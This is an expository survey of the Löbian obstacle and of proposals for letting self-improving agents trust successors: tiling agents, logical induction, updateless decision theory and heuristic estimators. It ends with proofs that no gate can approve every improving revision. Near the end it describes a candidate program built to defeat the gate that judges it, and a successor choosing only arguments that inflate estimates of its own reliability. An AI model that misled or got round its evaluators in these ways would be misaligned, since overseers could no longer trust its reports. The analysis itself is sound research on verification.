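Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is worth having only if the rewrites it finds are good. We would expect them to be good because the machine makes a rewrite only after proving that it is an improvement. To use this reasoning in a proof, the machine would have to prove that whatever follows from its axioms is true, which Löb's theorem prevents.

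Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this difficulty in a simpler setting. Their agent performs an action only if it has proved, in some theory T, that the action is safe, where "safe" can stand for any goal. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a successor worth building will find plans that the agent hasn't thought of.

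Fallenstein and Soares made this a general requirement, the Vingean principle, under which an agent should be able to approve a smarter successor without knowing what it will do. They named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who noticed that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. In the usual example, most people can't predict a champion chess program's next move, but they can still be confident that it will beat them.

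So the agent has only a general fact to go on, namely that the successor will perform an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs

□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every action b that the successor might take. This is the reflection principle for T, restricted to statements about safety. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a given action only if T already proves that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to verify every possible action in advance, which would be tedious for the safe ones and impossible, if T is sound, for the unsafe ones.

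Suppose that the successor will control a boiler, and that T proves that opening a certain valve is unsafe. The successor will open the valve only if T proves that this is safe, so to be sure that it won't, the agent has to show that T doesn't prove this. But an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so showing that T doesn't prove a particular one amounts to showing that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The agent therefore can't rule out that the successor will open the valve, even though they have the same axioms and follow the same rule, and this problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

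The same problem can arise without a successor. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a condition on which the machine is supposed to act, the machine can't act on the report. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. If the proof is astronomically long, it can't do that. The machine is also stuck if it has worked out for itself that such a proof exists but can't write the proof down.

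### A chain of weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, so one way round the obstacle is for each agent to build a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T be PA, and let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the theories built from it, as before, by adding one reflection principle after another. A chain of three successors then goes as follows:

1. The original agent reasons in T₃, which proves that T₂ is sound. It can approve a first successor that acts on proofs in T₂.
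2. The first successor can approve a second one that acts on proofs in T₁.
3. The second successor can approve a third one that acts on proofs in PA.

The third successor can't approve another agent that reasons in PA. It could still build simple machines whose every action it can check in advance, or agents that use only a finite part of PA's axioms. But this chain ends after three successors, while LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the aim of this research as an agent that "tiles" itself by generating others like it indefinitely.

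Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred successors. An agent that started with a theory combining T, T₁, T₂ and all the rest could choose how long the chain should be. But its first successor would have to reason in some particular T<sub>n</sub>, and n can only decrease from then on. Each agent can also prove less than the one that built it, which is an odd result for self-improvement.

### The procrastination paradox

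An endless series of theories, each proving that the next is sound, would keep the chain from running out. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if all the theories in such a series include PA, none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

To see why, suppose an endless line of agents must make sure that somebody presses a button, no matter when. Agent n is on duty on day n and reasons in the theory T<sub>n</sub>, where T₁, T₂ and so on now stand for the theories of the endless series. Every agent waits if its theory proves that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it itself.

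On the first day, agent 1 reasons that agent 2 will either press the button or wait. If agent 2 waits, that will be because T₂ proves that a later agent will press the button, and T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, so a later agent will press it. Either way, some agent after agent 1 presses the button. Agent 1 has proved this, so it waits. On the second day, agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 3 and also waits. Every agent waits, so nobody ever presses the button.

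Each theory therefore proves a false statement. The theories may still be consistent, because they may be true of the nonstandard numbers from the discussion of Artemov's argument. On that interpretation, an agent does press the button, but on a day after all the ordinary days.

A deadline would solve this problem. If someone has to press the button by day 100, agent 100 can't leave the task to anybody else, and will press the button as long as T₁₀₀ is consistent. Without a deadline, each agent correctly reasons that it could leave the task to the next one if the next one's theory were sound, so the task never gets done.

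### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein found a theory that every agent in the line can use, so that nothing has to get weaker. Start with PA and add a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms don't specify. Call the new theory T<sub>κ</sub>, and for every statement φ(κ) add the axiom

if κ > 0 and T<sub>κ</sub> proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

In other words, T<sub>κ</sub> accepts its own theorems after reducing κ by one.

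An agent using T<sub>κ</sub> acts only if it can prove that the action will keep things safe for the next κ steps. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. Building the successor takes one step, which the agent can check. After that, the successor will do only what T<sub>κ</sub> proves to be safe for κ steps. If κ is greater than zero, the agent can conclude that the successor's actions will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the building step gives the κ safe steps that the agent had to prove. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, and so on without end. The approach is called parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique for writing code that works with any type of data.

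T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent if PA is true. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so everything that T<sub>κ</sub> proves is true for κ = 0. When κ is 1, the new axioms mean only that T<sub>κ</sub>'s theorems are true for κ = 0, which we have just shown. So the theorems are also true for κ = 1, and the same argument works for 2, 3 and every other number. When φ is the statement 0 = 1, the new axiom implies that T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent if κ > 0. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because T<sub>κ</sub> can't prove that κ > 0.

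Because T<sub>κ</sub>'s theorems are true for every value of κ, the line of agents will stay safe for any number of steps. But only someone reasoning outside T<sub>κ</sub> can draw this conclusion. The agents prove at most that the line will stay safe for κ steps.

The method also suits only goals that can be counted off step by step, such as safety. The button story has no fixed number of days to count. An agent could try to prove that a later agent will press the button within κ days, but it will fail, because this claim is false when κ is 0 and all of T<sub>κ</sub>'s theorems are true in that case. The agent therefore presses the button itself. This avoids the paradox, but the agent can't leave such a task to a successor merely because the successor follows the same rule.

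### Weaver's assertibility

The agent's problem is that it can prove "T proves A" without being able to prove A. Weaver considers a simple remedy, which is to program the agent so that a proof of either statement counts as permission to act. This deals with the assistant's report and with the proof that is too long to write down. But he describes two cases that it doesn't cover:

- The agent needs to know that A(n) is true for every n, and it has proved only that T proves A(n) for every n. This is the gap between a selector proof and Con(PA).
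- The agent has proved "either A is true or T proves A" but doesn't know which.

The agent also can't simply delete every "T proves". PA proves the statement "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". Deleting "PA proves" from that statement gives "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false.

Weaver therefore introduces a new predicate, "is assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. His axioms include the following:

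- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A is assertible, and so is "if A then B", then B is assertible.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for all n, A(n)" is assertible.

He leaves out "if A is assertible, then A", the converse of the first axiom. Accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including any that had relied on it. He also gives up the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") for statements about assertibility.

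These omissions prevent a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then by the first axiom it is assertible, which L denies, so L is false. If we also had the missing principle that assertible sentences are true, it would follow that L isn't assertible. But that is what L says, so L would be true as well as false. Without the principle, the argument stops at "L is false".

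Weaver adds this predicate to any theory S that contains PA, along with an axiom that the axioms of the new theory are assertible. By following a proof line by line, the new theory can show that everything it proves is assertible. It can also show that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, since the new theory never infers A from "A is assertible".

An agent that may act whenever a condition is assertible can handle both of the remaining cases. If it has proved that its theory proves A(n) for every n, then each A(n) is assertible, and the third axiom makes "A(n) holds for every n" assertible too. If A is true or the theory proves A, then A is assertible either way.

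Weaver also proves that if S is sound, the new theory doesn't prove any false statement of arithmetic, or prove that such a statement is assertible. This guarantee would make it reasonable to let the agent act, but it assumes that S is sound. The new theory's proof that its own theorems are assertible doesn't depend on this assumption. For example, if S is PA + ¬Con(PA), the new theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, including the false theorem that PA is inconsistent.

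### Payor's chocolate

James Payor's 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* changes what the agent has to prove about its successors. In his example, people either offer a program chocolate or show it another program's source code and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designers want the program to take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but every program in every chain of successors must also take the chocolate.

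The natural approach is to call a program good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program that can be reached from it by a finite chain in which each program accepts the next. Equivalently, a program is good exactly when it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The first version of Payor's program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when T proves that Y is good.

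To accept a copy of itself, this program would need a proof in T that it accepts only good successors, that is, that

□(Y is good) → Y is good, for every program Y.

Let Y be a program that refuses the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T would prove that Y is good, although it isn't. So if T is sound, the first version rejects its own copy.

Payor replaces "good" with a new property, which I'll write as good*. A program is good* if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts a successor, T proves that the successor is good*. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", so Gödel's technique for self-reference can construct it. The second version of the program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. To accept a copy of itself, it now needs a proof of

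□(Y is good\*) → □(Y is good\*), for every program Y.

This is trivially true, so the second version accepts its copy. It also accepts the first version and every successor that the first version would have accepted.

One reader objected that a self-referring definition might have many solutions, so the program would trust only successors that used the same one. He withdrew the objection after noticing that, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

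The second version still rejects some programs that it ought to accept. Payor gives the example of a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y when T proves that T proves that Y is good*. This is safe if T is sound, because anything that T proves to be provable is then provable. To accept this program, the second version would need a proof of

□□(Y is good\*) → □(Y is good\*), for every program Y.

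If Y is the program that refuses the chocolate, Löb's theorem implies that T proves "T proves that Y is good*". But T can also refute "Y is good*", so T would prove that it is inconsistent, which a sound theory doesn't do.

Payor calls his method brittle and says that someone had suggested the idea at least 13 years earlier. The method works because the successor looks for the same kind of proof that the definition requires. The program proves only that each new successor will come with a proof, not that the whole chain will take the chocolate. Someone who believes that T is sound can go along the chain and conclude that what each proof shows is true, but that argument can't be made within T. If T is inconsistent, the program will accept any successor, including one that refuses the chocolate.

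The method would also be dangerous for a task like pressing the button. Suppose we call a program dutiful if it either presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves to be dutiful. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is then dutiful exactly when T proves that it is. The statement that this program is dutiful is Henkin's sentence, which led Löb to his theorem, and T proves it. A program that accepted every provably dutiful successor would therefore accept one that puts the task off forever. This can't happen with the chocolate if T is sound, because a chain that goes wrong must contain a program that refuses, and the program before it could not have accepted it.

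### Does the agent need a proof at all?

Critics of this research say that the obstacle arises only because the agent tries to prove something it could simply act on. The designers gave the agent T because they believe T is sound. They could also give it a rule for accepting any successor that acts only on proofs in T and follows the same rule. The agent would then never need to prove that T is sound. Milawa works in much this way, since it switches to a faithful new checker without proving that the original is sound.

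Defenders of the research reply that this only moves the assumption that T is sound into the rule for accepting successors, where the agent can't examine it. The rule also doesn't cover a successor that uses a stronger theory. If the agent may accept some stronger theories, the designers have to say which ones, and whatever test they choose will rest on a further assumption that the agent can't prove.

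The critics seem to be right about systems whose basic theory never changes, and PA or ZF is already strong enough for most practical purposes. The designers have to trust the theory in any case, and as Weaver's logic shows, a proof of self-trust within the theory wouldn't give them a reason to trust it. But the reply is a good one for a system that is supposed to improve its own standards of proof. None of the proposals above lets such a system work out for itself that a stronger theory is sound. They let it continue with the theory it has, or with theories it can already justify.

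Another way around the obstacle is to stop demanding certainty. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would approve their successors. A reader of Payor's post suggested allowing a small risk of failure at each generation, as long as the risks shrink quickly enough. If the first successor has a 0.5% chance of failing, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125% and so on, the risk that the chain ever fails is at most 1%. Payor answered that the agent would then need a reason to trust the probabilities.

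## Trusting one's future beliefs

An agent that accepts a small risk at each generation still needs a reason to trust its successor's probabilities. Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, in which the successor is the same person at a later time. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's beliefs satisfy

P<sub>now</sub>(A | P<sub>later</sub>(A) = r) = r.

If someone supposes that tomorrow they will believe A to degree r, then on that supposition they should believe A to degree r today. Their present belief is then the average of the beliefs they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a person who is 50% sure of rain on Saturday can expect the next forecast to move them, with equal chances, to 80% or 20%, but not to 80% or 60%, because they should then already be at 70%.

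Ordinary learning has this property. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, and who should therefore believe it already.

### Drugs and forgetting

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose someone expects a drug to make them 90% sure tomorrow that they can fly. Today, supposing that the drug works, they are only 1% sure. A bookmaker buys from them, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly. The deal is void unless the drug works. Tomorrow he sells them the same ticket for 90 cents. If the drug works, they lose 89 cents whether or not they can fly, and a small side bet lets the bookmaker profit even if the drug fails.

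David Christensen used a case like this in 1991 to argue against the principle. The person is right to doubt that they can fly, whatever they will think tomorrow. The loss shows that taking the drug is a bad idea, not that today's beliefs are flawed. A married couple with different opinions and a shared bank account would lose money to the bookmaker in the same way, though neither need be irrational.

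William Talbott pointed out in the same year that ordinary forgetting is enough to violate the principle. Someone who ate spaghetti this evening is certain of it now. In a year they will have forgotten, and if they eat spaghetti one night in ten, they will be about 10% sure that they ate it this evening. Their future uncertainty is no reason to be less than certain now.

A common repair limits the principle to people who are certain that they will learn only truths, respond to them correctly and forget nothing. But a system considering a revision has to decide whether the change will be more like learning or more like taking a drug. If the system assumes that the change will be like learning, then under the principle it should defer to its successor, but the principle doesn't help it judge whether that assumption is correct.

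### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem depends on three conditions that "T proves P" satisfies, but probabilities needn't satisfy them. Suppose we replace "T proves P" with "the system gives P a probability of at least 0.9". If the system gives 0.9 to both P and P → Q, the rules of probability guarantee only that Q has a probability of at least 0.8. So distribution, the condition that would require Q to reach 0.9 too, fails, and the proof of Löb's theorem uses it twice.

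With a threshold of 1 instead of 0.9, distribution holds again. Provability of provability then requires that whenever the system gives P a probability of 1, it also gives a probability of 1 to the statement that it does so. But exact self-knowledge leads to its own paradox. Let S be the sentence "the system's probability for S is below 0.5". If the probability is below 0.5, S is true, and a system that knew its own probabilities exactly would know this and have to raise the probability to 1. If the probability is 0.5 or more, S is false, and the system would have to lower it to 0, so it can't consistently assign S any probability.

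Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a way out in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their system knows its own probabilities as precisely as one likes, but not exactly. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Assigning S a probability above or below 0.5 still leads to a contradiction, but assigning it exactly 0.5 doesn't. The system is then certain that its probability for S lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and 50% sure that this probability is below 0.5. Christiano and his co-authors proved that some assignment of probabilities meets the requirement for all sentences at once.

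The drawback is that the system can be wrong about itself by an infinitely small amount. If G is the sentence "the system's probability for G is below 1", the system has to give G a probability of 1. It is therefore certain that this probability is below 1, and also certain that it is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on. Löb's theorem does not apply to the system with a threshold of 1, because provability of provability fails for G. Demski and colleagues note that no real computer could run such a system.

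### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction is a method that a computer can run in principle. It starts with a slow program that lists the theorems of a theory such as PA, one after another. Each statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The system's probability for a statement on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell the ticket that day.

The traders in this market are efficient programs, meaning their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each trader places orders that depend on the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it is compatible with the theorems listed so far. A logical inductor is a system whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

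This requirement implies that the price of every statement must eventually settle down, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of those three outcomes must eventually add up to about $1, however long the program takes to run. If no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

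Garrabrant and colleagues also construct an inductor:

1. Each day they combine a growing list of traders into one large trader. Every trader has a limited budget, and those further down the list have less influence.
2. They look for prices at which the large trader can't expect to gain much. Such prices exist because each trader has to adjust its orders gradually as prices change. It can't, for example, buy a hundred tickets at 49.9 cents and none at 50.
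3. They use prices at which the large trader gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. Its total gain is therefore less than $1.

An inductor that is given PA's theorems learns to trust PA's consistency only for proofs of bounded length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. But its probability for the general statement Con(PA) never approaches 1, because PA's theorems don't rule out a nonstandard proof of 0 = 1. If a theory is inconsistent, the inductor can learn to distrust it long before anyone could find the contradiction.

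### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor doesn't expect its beliefs to drift in any particular direction. As n grows, its probability for a statement on day n approaches the probability it expects to have on a later day f(n), such as day 2n. It also has a property close to van Fraassen's principle. Loosely,

P<sub>now</sub>(φ | P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Even if the inductor currently thinks φ is unlikely, its probability for φ, on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, is at least about 95%. Total Trust requires something similar for every quantity, not just the truth of a statement.

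The exact theorem replaces the condition "P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p" with a weight w. This weight is 0 if the later probability is p or less and 1 if it is above p + δ, and it rises in a straight line in between. Counting φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is

E<sub>n</sub>(w × φ) ≳ p × E<sub>n</sub>(w),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to nothing as n grows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the weight as giving the inductor only limited precision about its later beliefs. Without this, the theorem would be false.

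To see why, let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), the inductor's probability for φ will be below 0.5". If that probability will be 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor's current probability for φ on that supposition should be 0. The loose version with a sharp threshold would require it to be at least 0.5.

With the weight, the conflict disappears. On day f(n), traders will buy φ if its price is below 50 cents and sell it if the price is above, so the price ends up extremely close to 50 cents. Suppose it is within 0.01 cents, and let δ be 0.01. There are two cases to compare:

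- If p = 0.5, the left side is 0, because φ is true only when the later price is below 50 cents, where the weight is 0. But the weight is at most 0.01 even if the price is slightly above 50 cents, so the right side is at most 0.005. It shrinks towards 0 as the price gets closer to 50 cents.
- If p = 0.48, the weight is 1, because a price of about 50 cents is well above the threshold. The left side is then the inductor's present probability for φ, which is about 0.5, and the right side is 0.48.

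The inductor therefore trusts its later beliefs in general but can still predict that they will go wrong on a paradox. It assigns φ a very low probability conditional on its later probability for φ being exactly 0.5, but a probability of about 0.5 if the condition is only that the later probability is very close to 0.5.

The theorem covers a single program as it runs for longer, without ever forgetting a theorem or having its reasoning impaired. A revision M′ would be a different program, which the theorem doesn't cover. If M′ is efficient, an inductor can still learn from it, because one of the traders could bet on its answers. If those bets kept making money, the prices would have to move towards M′'s answers. But this trust in M′ would depend on how well its answers had matched PA's theorems, which come from outside the market.

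### No date for reliability

All these guarantees hold in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets every price to zero on day 23. The same is true of changes on any finite number of days, so the first million days of prices could be nonsense.

There is also no general way to calculate when the inductor's probabilities will become reliable. Suppose a program could give us, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the inductor's probability would be within that margin of 1 if the statement were a theorem. We could then decide whether a statement is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. The first would go through the list of theorems for the statement. The second would try every margin, looking for a day after the program's date on which the probability is still outside that margin. One search would always succeed,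 because the inductor's probability for a statement that isn't a theorem never approaches 1. But no program can decide which statements are theorems of PA, so no program can supply these dates.

The inductor can also trust its later beliefs when they are false. Suppose its list of theorems comes from PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but proves the falsehood that PA is inconsistent. The inductor's probability for this falsehood will approach 1. It will also expect, correctly, that no proof of 0 = 1 in PA is short enough to turn up by any date it can calculate, so the absence of a proof will never count against its belief. The self-trust theorem holds for this inductor as well as for one that uses PA, so it doesn't expect its future beliefs to mislead it, although they will on this question.

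### Trust as not wanting to interfere

A system passes on more than its beliefs, since its successor also has to act. Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of action. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, and the two agents can be the same agent at different times. A design "tiles" if agents built to that design trust their later selves.

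Their 2025 results, which they call sketches, concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the standard example, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $100, but only if she predicts that it would have handed over the $10 after heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a commitment to pay was worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45, so the UDT agent pays.

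Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses the best action for the situation the agent is in. He noticed that this can fail when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it chose green the first time, red is the better second choice, even though choosing green both times would have earned the most. His second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing a whole policy, which specifies an action for every situation the agent might face.

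Demski and colleagues show that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. They need only one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that a policy's value depends on what the agent outwardly does and not on whether it does so by modifying itself. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it. In their example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot pretends to do so and later behaves as the rewired robot would have. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice covering everything, so it never has to trust its later decisions. Making a single choice also goes against the Vingean principle.

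The first theorem for UDT 1.0 adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy, considered on its own, must also look at least as good as what the agent does. This rules out the button trap, where green looks worse at each step to an agent that expects red. But the assumption is close to what the theorem is meant to explain. Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent "believes its own decisions are good".

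### A better theorem, and what it assumes

Their next theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 from five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes the agent's response to just one other situation, and can't force a further modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to, on the supposition that one would respond in the forced way anyway.
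- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent values "my later action will be the one from the best pair of present and later actions" at least as highly as that best pair itself.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action from the best pair is also the one that looks best when considered alone.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this leads to.

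Suppose the agent could rewire itself today to press the green button tomorrow. The proof shows that this is worth no more than some ordinary action:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then pressing green.
2. That combination can't be worth more than the best pair of actions for today and tomorrow.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than today's best action combined with "tomorrow I will do whatever the best pair contains".
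4. By Action Coordination, this means "tomorrow I will do whatever looks best".
5. The agent already knows that it will do whatever looks best, so it can drop this supposition. What remains is the value of today's best ordinary action.

This is closer to real trust, because the agent reasons about how it will decide without knowing what it will decide. The argument depends mostly on the third step, and a small example shows what that step requires. Ignoring today's action, suppose the agent will choose tomorrow between A, which it values at 10, and B, which it values at 8. It knows that it will pick whichever option its calculation ranks first, but thinks there is a 20% chance that this will be B. If ranking B first would simply be a mistake, then "whatever I rank first" is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. This is less than 10, so the assumption fails. The agent would also rather act now to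 force itself to choose A tomorrow, which is the kind of self-modification that the theorem is supposed to rule out.

The agent might instead think that its calculation would rank B first only if B really were worth 12 and A were still worth 10. "Whatever I rank first" is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4, and the assumption holds. The assumption therefore requires the agent to believe either that it makes no errors when it compares its options or that its apparent errors will be improvements on average. This belief is narrower than "my decisions are good", but it is still a form of self-trust, and the theorem assumes it.

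Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say that it almost violates the Vingean principle. In an appendix, they prove another version of the theorem with different assumptions, but it also requires the agent to have faith that its chosen action achieves the highest value.

All the values in these theorems are the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong, like the Gödel machine's false axiom about the lever. An agent with wrong estimates can still satisfy all five assumptions, so it may not want to interfere with a successor that does badly.

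### Why tiling is hard for logical inductors

In the proof, the agent also forms expectations about its own expectations, which ordinary probability theory doesn't handle well. Logical inductors can do this approximately, so Demski and colleagues use them as a starting point for a more realistic theorem, though several obstacles remain.

UDT relies on what the agent would have wanted at the outset, but an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent should take later thinking into account unless it has a good reason not to. How to do this is fairly clear when the agent learns from observations. Suppose the predictor's coin may be biased, and she lets the agent watch some practice tosses first. If she considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, it should pay as long as it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. If she averages over all the practice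 tosses it might have seen, it should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet found the matching rule for what an inductor learns by thinking.

Another obstacle is the length of the sentences involved. To plan for every state of belief it might reach, the agent needs probabilities for sentences that describe those states. But a sentence that lists all of an inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any sentence it has yet assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this problem, but not with the others.

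Under a limited tiling result, an agent built on logical inductors won't, in the limit, prefer to hand over its next few decisions to another program. The result covers only a fixed number of decisions, and the agent must be able to work out in advance what the other program would do, which excludes any program cleverer than itself. For longer periods, more approximate equalities have to hold at once, and there may never be a day on which they all do. An agent also has less reason to defer to a future self that will have forgotten some of what it knows now. And because an agent never sees the results of the rewrites it didn't make, it may never discover that it was wrong about them.

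### Heuristic estimators

An inductor learns which kinds of reasoning to trust from their results. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want a "heuristic estimator" that can recognise a good but inconclusive argument directly. Unlike a proof checker, it takes a statement and any number of arguments and gives a probability, which it may revise when given another argument.

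Christiano and colleagues' main example is the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If we have no reason to think that whether x is prime is related to whether x + 2 is, we can multiply the probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. This grows without limit, so the conjecture is almost certainly true. The same argument also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but it ignores the fact that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A good estimator would accept the first argument and drop the second when given this objection. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that such an estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all of them.

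Christiano and colleagues suggest that such an estimator might be able to trust itself without running into Löb's theorem or similar obstructions. They call an estimator sound if some further argument can always raise the probability of a true statement back above a fixed level. This is much weaker than soundness in logic. They also construct a self-referring sentence which shows that no estimator can become certain of every truth, but they found no similar argument against soundness. They say a sound estimator could still be unsure whether it was sound, and would give the self-referring sentence a probability slightly below 1. These ideas come from a section on consistency that they describe as speculative and advise most readers to skip, and nobody can test them without an actual estimator.

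Even a perfect estimator's output would depend on the arguments it was given. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano and colleagues intend an estimator to weigh the arguments it receives, not generate its own, so its output is only as sophisticated as those arguments. Valid arguments can also mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. A successor that supplied the arguments about its own reliability could choose only those that raised the estimate of that reliability. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some.

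## Whether any gate can recognise every improvement

A successor that chooses which arguments to submit has an advantage if it knows how the gate will evaluate them. Moser and colleagues consider the extreme case, a candidate that contains the gate's own code. They use it to prove that no gate that always halts can judge every revision correctly if a revision can be any program.

A gate that classified every revision correctly would be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting all of them). It is easy to achieve just one of these, either soundness by rejecting every revision or completeness by accepting every revision.

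### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on the program's behaviour and some programs have it while others don't. Behaviour here means what a program outputs for each input and whether it halts. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. For example, if a tool could recognise every program that squares its input, we could use it to check whether any program A halts. We would write a new program that runs A, ignores the result and then squares its own input. The new program computes squares exactly when A halts, so the tool could be used to decide whether any program halts, which Turing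 proved impossible.

Rice's theorem applies to the property "scores higher than the present program" if the present program is fixed and the score depends only on behaviour. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wiedermann with applying the theorem to self-improvement in 2012. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof also shows what a candidate that defeats the gate looks like.

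### A candidate that contains the gate

Their score J is very simple. A program scores 1 if it halts and prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The present program p prints 0, so it scores 0. For any gate V, the candidate q then does the following:

1. It runs V on the pair (p, q) to find out whether V accepts q as a replacement for p.
2. If V accepts, q prints 0.
3. If V rejects, q prints 1.

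The first step requires q to have access to its own code, which Kleene's theorem makes possible. Because V always halts, q does too. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is better than p, so V isn't complete.

The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, provided that some program scores higher than another. The candidate behaves like the worse program if V accepts it and like the better one if V rejects it.

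If V is sound, it must reject q, so q prints 1, which anyone can confirm by running it. The output depends on the verdict V would give, so q would still print 1 if someone overruled V and installed it. We could build a second gate that works like V but accepts q. This gate would still be sound and would recognise one more improvement, but the same method would produce another candidate that it missed. Similarly, adding Con(PA) to PA gives a stronger theory that still can't prove its own consistency.

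### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

Picking one improvement from a list of proposals requires less than judging every candidate, but Moser and colleagues show that no gate can always do it when the list contains an improvement, even if the gate can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. In their counterexample, the first proposal prints 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if the gate doesn't. All the other proposals are copies of p. If the gate picks the first proposal, its choice is no better than p. If it picks a copy or nothing, it misses an improvement.

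Using randomness doesn't make a sound and complete gate possible. Suppose a gate tosses coins and, for every pair of programs, gives the right verdict with a probability of at least two-thirds. If it halts however the coins land, there are only finitely many sequences of tosses for each pair. An ordinary program could go through them all, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least a half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which can't exist. This argument doesn't rule out a low average error rate on a sample of the revisions that a system is likely to propose.

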